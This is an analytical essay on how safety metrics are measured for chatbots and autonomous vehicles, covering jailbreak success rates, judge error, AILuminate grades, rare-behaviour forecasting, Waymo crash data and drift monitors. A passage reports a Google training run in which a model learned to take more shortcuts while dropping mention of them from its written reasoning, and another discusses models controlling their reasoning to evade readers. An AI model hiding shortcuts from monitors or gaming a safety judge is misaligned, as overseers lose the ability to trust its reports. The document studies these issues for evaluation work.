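Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of violating the requirement each time someone sends it a certain prompt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one violation in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
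| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

Violation rates based on different numbers of attempts can't be compared, because one tester could report 1% and another 63% for the same chatbot.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study in which one attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31 on the same model. The study's researchers generated 392 answers to each prompt for the first method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

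They also took 160 plain requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to one of the safest models in that study. The model gave at least one violating answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on this model, so repetition may account for much of that method's apparent success. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

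The formula above applies to one prompt at a time, so it can give the wrong many-attempt rate when applied to a single-attempt rate averaged over many prompts. Suppose two chatbots both have a single-attempt rate of 20% over 100 prompts. The first always violates the requirement on 20 of the prompts and never on the others. The second has a 20% chance of a violation on every prompt. After 49 attempts per prompt, the first still has a rate of 20%, while the second has a rate of almost 100%.

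Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in an experiment. As they made a model's answers more random, its single-attempt violation rate stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the share of prompts with at least one violation in 49 attempts rose. Many prompts that had almost never produced a violation now had a small chance of producing one on each attempt, and 49 attempts were often enough for one to occur.

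Testing a single attempt is reasonable for a user who asks a question once, but somebody who wants dangerous instructions can keep asking. The requirement should therefore state the number of attempts, just as Pai's requirement for the sign detector applies to a whole taxi operation instead of a single image.

### Prompts that aren't dangerous

The 160 requests were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even with one attempt and no attack, the models in the original study were counted as violating the policies on 31% to 52% of the requests, and on 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests did not break the policies as intended.

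Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two was clearly allowed. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but those rates are weak evidence that the models were unsafe. A model that refused all ten requests would have had a perfect score but been less useful.

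The mix of prompts also matters, for the same reason that a driving test needs an operational profile. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each of twelve hazard categories, so a defamatory answer counts as much as one that helps someone build a chemical weapon in the overall score. A company that runs a chatbot for patients would probably want to weight the categories differently.

### When the judge makes mistakes

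Let α be the true violation rate, h the share of real violations that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly labels as violations. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = h · α + f · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of answers correctly for each system, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The values of h and f that produce this result follow from the formula:

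| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Violations caught (h) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False alarms (f) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Equal accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example, a study in which the judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

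False alarms distort measured violation rates most when violations are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 1%. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.2% would have a measured rate of about 1.18%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would measure about 1.09%. The second chatbot commits violations half as often, but its measured rate is only 8% lower, and more than nine in ten of the violations the judge reports for it are false alarms.

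Testers can correct for this if they know h and f for each system:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the table. To estimate h and f, people must label a sample of each system's answers separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report the judge's performance this way. The correction is also sensitive to small errors when violation rates are low. With a measured rate of 1.09%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would roughly double the corrected rate or bring it close to zero.

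*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for leaving their diagnosis qualitative and not working out which gaps in the evidence more data would close. Their formula gives part of the answer, since more prompts reduce the effect of chance but don't change h or f. With a million prompts, the two systems would still have measured rates of 0.46 and 0.60, and the testers would be more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

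### How AILuminate turns a rate into a grade

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and researchers, and handles some of these problems better than most tests. Every chatbot gets the same confidential prompts, one attempt at each, and the same judge, which combines the verdicts of several language models. The result is a grade that depends mostly on a reference system:

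| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate using the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, meaning models that most developers could run themselves. The rate is the worse of their two scores, so both models are certain to get "Good" or better, however many violations they produce.

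The grades can also change when the chatbots don't. Suppose the reference rate falls from 2% to 1% because better small models come out:

| Chatbot's violation rate | Grade with a 2% reference | Grade with a 1% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Very Good | Good |
| 2.5% | Good | Fair |
| 3.5% | Fair | Poor |

Ghosh and colleagues want this effect because it raises expectations as the technology improves. It also means that buyers can't compare grades based on different reference systems, or tell from a grade how often a chatbot violates the rules. A hospital that can tolerate only one violation in 10,000 answers needs the rate itself, because even "Excellent" allows ten times as many.

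Judge error also affects the grades. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. These add similar amounts to the scores of the chatbot and the reference system, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is substantially reduced because both scores contain the same bias, but this is only partly right. Suppose the judge catches 95% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 2%. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 4% and a reference system with a true rate of 1% would get measured rates of 5.7% and 2.9%. The chatbot would be graded "Fair" because the measured ratio is just under 2, when its true ratio of 4 is "Poor". A chatbot with a true rate of 0.4% would drop from "Very Good" to "Good".

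With the same judge, no chatbot could get "Excellent", because even one that never violated the rules would have a measured rate of 2%, twenty times the threshold. Each hazard category also gets its own grade from only 1,000 prompts, so a chatbot can have at most one labelled violation in a category and still be graded "Excellent" there.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the range of error can span more than one grade. They also warn that the prompts imitate naive or moderately knowledgeable users, and that an expert attacker would get substantially more violations. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a page of French-language results, adds that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness. The page lists three systems whose providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit their results, so the published grades don't cover the whole market.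 MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark that measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack.

### Forecasting violations that no test has seen

A test may contain 1,000 prompts, while a popular chatbot answers far more every minute. If none of the 1,000 answers is a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, according to the confidence bounds used for the sign detector. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same prompts.

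Some language model tests measure the probability that a prompt produces a violation, called its elicitation probability, instead of recording one answer per prompt. Two prompts may both get a safe answer even if one produces a violation with probability one in a million and the other with probability one in a hundred. A yes-or-no label hides this difference, just as it hides the difference between aircraft 1 m and 4.5 m from the centreline.

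The riskiest of 100,000 prompts will normally be riskier than the riskiest of 1,000. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest and smallest values in a sample, suggests how quickly the risk grows. Let p(n) be the violation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large enough n, the method assumes

−ln(−ln p(n)) = a + b · ln n

This is a straight line when the left side is plotted against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger numbers. In an invented example, the test establishes the first two rows and the line gives the other two:

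| Prompts | Violation probability of the riskiest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −ln p by a third, where p is the highest violation probability of any prompt in the set. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no violations, but could expect a set of 100,000 to include a prompt with a violation probability of 1.7%.

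For the most dangerous information, the risk that matters is the chance of at least one violation in the whole deployment. The forecasts can be combined to give this chance, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts, where p is the probability that a prompt produces a violation. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky.

One method uses results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest violation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Researchers tested it on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 prompts for each. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates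 are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those errors may not matter in practice. Confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion is an error of three orders of magnitude, but both probabilities are tiny. The average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

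Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation. A chatbot can word the same instructions in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method also predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would have a violation probability above one half. This test is closer to what a developer needs to know, though a keyword check is a crude way to detect violations.

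The method assumes that the ten riskiest test prompts already lie on the straight part of the line, and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real requests. A developer can't fully check either assumption before release. The second is doubtful for misuse, because people who want dangerous instructions change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests takes six. They suggest repeating the forecast on real requests after release, which would shorten the extrapolation and reveal changes in what people ask.

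### When training removes the evidence

All of these measurements assume that the link between the metric and the behaviour stays the same. Training can break that link if developers reward a model for a good score.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, discuss a case at Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as getting a high score on a task without solving it as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes it as a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and gives these changes over the course of training:

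| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting only the wording would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

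The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it either by solving the task properly or by leaving out the incriminating words. Training reinforced any behavior that reduced the penalty. In a comparable run without the penalty, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this was only one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

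Google now avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It could detect the problem only because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. More generally, developers need at least one measure that is not used in training, and they have to notice when its results differ from those of the measure they are improving. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and the details of its judge secret for a similar reason. A developer with a copy of the judge could filter out exactly the answers it flags and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

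### Do safety scores just follow capability?

A safety score can also improve because models are becoming more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the scores of dozens of chat models on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model without doing any new safety work and present the higher score as progress in safety.

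The improvement can still be real. A more capable model may be better at recognising that an innocent-looking question is part of a plan to hurt someone, which makes its users safer. But the score is poor evidence that the company's safety work achieved anything. To measure the effect of that work, testers have to compare models of similar capability. If a new model has a violation rate of 2%, down from its predecessor's 3%, but other equally capable models also have rates of about 2%, greater capability is enough to explain the drop.

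The harm a violation does also depends on the model's capability. Instructions for making a poison are more dangerous from a model that gets the chemistry right, but a violation rate counts usable and useless instructions equally. As models become more capable, the expected harm can therefore rise while the violation rate falls.

*Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

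The 2024 results come from older models and benchmarks, and some newer safety measures seem to depend more on who trained the model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) discusses CoTControl, a benchmark that tests how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. A high score is bad for anyone who relies on reading that reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models, and even weaker Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's. This is a forum comment based on one chart, but if scores simply rose with capability, the older and weaker models would score lower. The benchmark didn't exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so people were using the model before anyone had measured this weakness.

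## Observation of systems in use: crash rates, warning indicators and drift

Once a system is in use, engineers can count actual harm instead of estimating it from test images or simulated collisions. They also don't have to guess how often fog or night driving will occur, because the data include these conditions as often as users drive in them.

Crash data come late because serious crashes are rare, so a meaningful count takes many millions of miles, and preparing the data takes more time. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) was published in July 2026, but its comparison of driverless cars and human drivers ends in December 2024. It covers 50 million miles driven by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far, partly with newer software.

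### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. The newest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers of crashes. Its ranges are calculated with the standard formula for rare events, assuming that the human rate is exact.

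| Outcome | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so its page shows a 100% reduction for both. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would almost certainly have had at least one. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a 15% chance of having none.

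The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed study behind the method, found a similar reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with 96% fewer injury crashes (range 87% to 99%).

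Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark. The rate of these crashes fell by 48%, so their larger share does not mean that the cars have become worse at avoiding them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to the US regulator. This comparison needs no mileage data, but without it the paper cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

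In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo cars were struck from behind 13 times and struck another vehicle twice. Their rate of being struck was 40% lower than human drivers', but the range for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the reduction could be due to chance.

### What counts as a crash

The largest source of dispute is that companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, the US regulator required companies to report any physical contact involving a driverless car, however slight. Human drivers normally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't do even that. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where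 Teoh and colleagues did their study.)

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. After removing duplicates from 1,692 records from all companies, they had 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

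The answer to that question changes the result completely. The human rate in the study is 4.06 per million miles, and the same Waymo miles give:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, where the ratio to the human rate is 0.32, with a range of 0.25 to 0.40. That range accounts for chance but not for the judgement about which crashes to include. Counting every "maybe" is the cautious choice, and the first row is unfair to Waymo because it includes contacts that no human driver would report. I find the 68% reduction credible as a rough lower figure for these crashes, though another team reading the same reports could get a somewhat different number.

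The mix of cities makes almost no difference to the total. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human miles came largely from Phoenix and Los Angeles. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Comparing crash rates measured in different units can be misleading. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the company's relative crash rate look almost twice as high.

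### Which human drivers

The two sources differ most for San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27, less than a fifth of that.

Part of the gap comes from Waymo's deliberate correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and the same correction would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. Geography probably accounts for much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which are mainly dense areas where people crash more.

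Waymo's benchmark matches its cars' driving more closely than Teoh and colleagues' does, but it depends on more modelling. Teoh and colleagues' simpler benchmark compares city driving with driving across a whole region. Waymo's cars do better than both benchmarks. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures show a 76% reduction, but that estimate is based on only five crashes and could be anywhere from about 43% to 92%.

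Empty cars also lower the injury figures. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving these empty cars injured no one, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit separate from better driving. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

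Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles that it worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers generally. It also found 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

None of these benchmarks is a threshold for acceptable safety. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a system "safe". Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for even this comparison. In the study, Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 50 crashes that people might report to the police, and Waymo had 89, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell which had the lower rate.

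### Fatal crashes

The formula for trials without a failure also works for miles. Take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average in the 2010s. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, it must drive

2.9957 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of this.

But 1.09 is the wrong benchmark for these cars. It counts deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on ordinary roads in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The requirements at that rate are:

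| Fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |

At 271 million miles, a fleet could therefore have one fatal crash and still show a lower rate than human drivers, but not two. Whether Waymo meets this limit is unclear because it counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and the three it reports may include deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatalities. That is a reasonable basis for planning, because even a fleet with half the human rate would have only a 20% chance of no more than one fatal crash over this distance.

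The newest mileage is therefore enough to determine whether Waymo's cars have fewer injury, airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, but not yet enough to compare fatal crashes reliably.

### Near misses and hard braking

Waymo's three serious crashes amount to one per 90 million miles. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at that rate one would occur about every 23 weeks. If a software update doubled the rate, one would occur about every 11 weeks, and it could take years to distinguish the increase from chance. Engineers therefore need to measure events that happen more often.

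Near misses and hard braking are the usual warning indicators. A near miss might be defined as any moment when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and hard braking as any deceleration above 0.4 g. Both are proxy metrics, so their usefulness depends on whether they rise and fall with the crash rate.

Some evidence from human drivers supports the use of warning indicators. A study of 100 instrumented cars in the United States recorded 69 crashes and 761 near misses in about a year. In a 2010 analysis, Guo, Klauer and colleagues found that the frequencies of crashes and near misses were strongly related, but that risk factors looked less dangerous when near misses were counted with crashes than when crashes were counted alone. In 2012, Simons-Morton and colleagues reported on 42 newly licensed teenagers whose cars recorded hard braking, sharp turns and similar events. The rate of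 these events had a correlation of 0.60 with the combined rate of crashes and near misses. Because near misses are much more common than crashes, this correlation is weaker evidence about crashes than it may seem.

A relationship found in human drivers may not hold for a machine. Waymo's crash data allow a rough test at a higher level of severity, using injury crashes as the proxy for serious ones. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious crashes, roughly three times the actual count of three. Chance alone would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. Waymo counts every alleged injury, however slight, which may explain part of the difference.

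The ratio also differs between companies. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough for a person to report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The same number of reported crashes would therefore include about twice as many serious ones at Cruise as at Waymo.

Developers can also change the hard-braking count directly. If they reward a car for braking gently, it will brake hard less often, including when a child steps into the road, so the count would improve as the car became more dangerous. Conversely, a car that reacts early to doubtful objects may brake hard often and hit very little, though it gives the driver behind less time to react. The count is most useful for comparing a system with itself under the same braking rules, alongside crashes, which developers can't tune away.

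### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can't decide when to act from a count of near misses alone. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this by linking each indicator to the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of the standard, describes a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

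For example, suppose again that the airport sign detector fails on 1% of approaches in fog and never in clear air. Its overall failure rate is then half the limit if 1% of all approaches are in fog, and equal to the limit if 2% are. Its safety case claims that at most 1% of approaches are in fog.

The engineers count foggy approaches in each batch of 1,000. If the claim is true, they should see about ten, and the chance of seeing 19 or more is below 1%. So they set the rule:

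- **Claim:** at most 1% of approaches are in fog.
- **Indicator:** foggy approaches per 1,000.
- **Threshold:** 19 or more.
- **Response:** restrict the detector in fog and recalculate the failure rate.

If the true share is 2%, the indicator has about a 62% chance of crossing the threshold in the first 1,000 approaches. In the same period, the detector would miss an average of 0.2 signs. The engineers would therefore probably learn that their argument had failed long before they saw enough missed signs to prove it.

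The threshold is a compromise. At 15, the indicator would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms, and at 25 it would often miss a doubling of fog. An indicator can only test a claim that someone has written down, and this one tests only the claim about fog. If the detector began to fail because the airport had repainted its signs, the fog count would stay normal.

Crash rates can play the same role at the top of the argument. Waymo describes its published record as a post-release check on the process it used to decide that its cars were ready.

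### When the history of a metric misleads

A chart of the same metric over several years may not describe the same thing throughout.

Most of Waymo's published crash rates combine all its miles since the start, which can hide the effect of a new software release. Suppose a release doubled the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After four weeks and 16 million miles, it would have had about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. Engineers looking at that release alone would see a clear warning, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71. Waymo correctly explains that splitting the miles would reduce statistical power, and this is especially true for serious crashes. For injury crashes, however, it now has enough miles to report recent periods separately as well.

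A combined crash rate depends on where the miles are driven. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If human drivers drove 80% of their miles in Phoenix and 20% in San Francisco, their combined rate would be 2.9. With the shares reversed, it would be 5.8, even though they drove no worse in either city.

In June 2025, the US regulator raised the threshold for reporting damage to about the level that applies to human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes in their sample to be too minor for a person to report. A chart of all reported crashes per mile could therefore fall steeply in mid-2025 even if the driving didn't change. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, so those outcomes are more reliable for tracking trends.

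The human crash rate used as a benchmark can also change. In Phoenix, the number of human drivers in police-reported crashes fell by almost 1% between 2023 and 2024, but the rate per mile rose by 22% because the official estimate of miles driven dropped from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. In San Francisco, the mileage estimate rose sharply and the crash rate fell by a quarter. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states report mileage. They found that this didn't alter their overall conclusions, but a comparison based on Phoenix in 2024 alone would have overstated Waymo's safety advantage.

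Despite all this, the main result has been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo reported an 82% reduction at about 170 million miles and again at 271 million. The later figures include the earlier miles, so they aren't independent, but about 100 million of the 271 million miles came after the first of those two reports.

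IIHS concludes that the federal data are not yet good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, and the regulator to keep one clear record per crash.

### SafeML: has the input changed?

A learned component can also receive inputs unlike its training data. SafeML, introduced by Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues, checks for this by measuring how far new inputs have moved from that data. The method doesn't require waiting for errors or knowing the correct outputs for the new inputs.

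Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, apply it to a simulated convoy of vehicles that read speed limit signs. Their distance measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set must change to match those in the other. If three training pixels have brightness values of 100, 120 and 140, and three new ones have values of 130, 150 and 170, the distance is 30.

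To test whether a distance is unusual, the program then draws many random samples from the training data and measures how far each is from the whole set. The p-value is the share of samples that are at least as far away as the new input. If four of 1,000 samples are, the p-value is 0.004.

The program does this for the red, green and blue parts of an image, and treats the network's answer as unreliable if the lowest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. (According to one sentence in the paper, all three colours must differ, but the formula requires only one to differ.) The warning goes into a Bayesian network, a model of how causes affect each other, along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. The model assigns one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader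 and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

Even if nothing has changed, each colour has about a 1% chance of a p-value that low. The chance of a false alarm is therefore between 1% and 3% per image, depending on how closely the colours vary together. At ten images a second, that means a false alarm every 3 to 10 seconds, so the program would need to wait for several warnings or check images in batches. With a large enough batch, though, even a trivial shift in colour gives a tiny p-value.

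The more basic objection is that an input's distance from the training data doesn't measure how dangerous it is. An orange sunset changes the colour of every image, but the network may still recognise every sign. A strip of tape that turns a 30 into an 80 on a speed-limit sign changes only a few pixels, but the vehicle may speed up. Errors also occur on familiar inputs. The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed 35% of people on clear days, the most ordinary conditions in its data, and a perfect drift monitor would have detected no drift.

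There is little direct evidence on the link between distance and accuracy. *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) adapted the idea to machine learning on simulated quantum computers and compared four distance measures with accuracy on four datasets. The best correlation was 0.54, which is not statistically significant with so few datasets. This version also measures the distance between a model's right and wrong answers rather than between old and new inputs, so it is a weak test of the original method.

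SafeML is easier to defend as a safety performance indicator than as a measure of risk. Every failure rate from a test set depends on the assumption that inputs in use resemble the test inputs. If the training and test data are alike, a large drift from the training data puts that assumption in doubt. Engineers then have to label a sample of the new inputs and remeasure the failure rate, which may be higher, lower or unchanged.

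## Interviews, case studies and standards: how engineers choose a metric

A drift monitor such as SafeML works only if somebody has decided which inputs count as normal and how large a change should raise an alarm. Engineers in industry say they struggle with both decisions.

### What practitioners say is missing

In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) report ten interviews with people who work on safety-critical machine learning, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. They sorted the answers into 17 challenges.

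Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied the training data should be, or for when a dataset was complete. One had agreed to collect data in varying weather and then wondered how much of it should show rain, snow or darkness. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the study, quotes a researcher who suggested entropy as a measure of variety but admitted, "I don't really have an answer."

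Entropy measures how evenly data are spread over a set of categories:

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is each category's share of the data. If a dataset has equal shares of clear weather, rain, fog and snow, its entropy is 2 bits. If 97% of the images show clear weather and each of the others has 1%, it is 0.24 bits. But a dataset with 97% fog and 1% of each of the others also has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so entropy doesn't show whether a dataset has enough of the conditions that matter. It also doesn't account for any condition that nobody listed.

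Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics or limits for runtime monitors. Many networks report a confidence value with each answer, but the interviewees didn't know what value was high enough. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence to measured performance. If only 700 of 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, for example, a cut-off of 0.9 gives much less protection than it seems to. Commercial secrecy makes this harder, and one interviewee's supplier wouldn't explain how its network worked.

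Time limits are easier to set. Another interviewee told Malleswaran and Dinakaran that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, leads engineers to divide the time available for handling a fault into detection time and reaction time. A monitor therefore has a deadline, even if nobody knows what confidence value should trigger it.

More recent interviews suggest that thresholds can also go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 and found that accuracy thresholds and acceptance criteria often lag behind changes to the models. Interviewees also described different ways of judging a new version. A machine-learning engineer would accept a worse result in one area if a more important one improved, while a solution architect calculated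 accuracy in every scenario and used the worst. Suppose an update raises recall in daylight from 0.95 to 0.98 but lowers it in fog from 0.90 to 0.85. The engineer might accept the update, but the architect's worst-case figure would drop from 0.90 to 0.85.

These studies can show that a problem exists and why people think it occurs, but not how common it is. In five of Heyn and colleagues' ten interviews, people reported trouble with monitor metrics. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent with anything from 19% to 81% of practitioners having that trouble, and it wasn't random, because company contacts suggested the candidates. The workshop that checked the findings drew on the same research project and included three of the interviewees. Both studies come from Gothenburg and rely heavily on the Swedish car industry, so they are not fully independent. Neither compares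 the safety of systems built with and without clear metrics.

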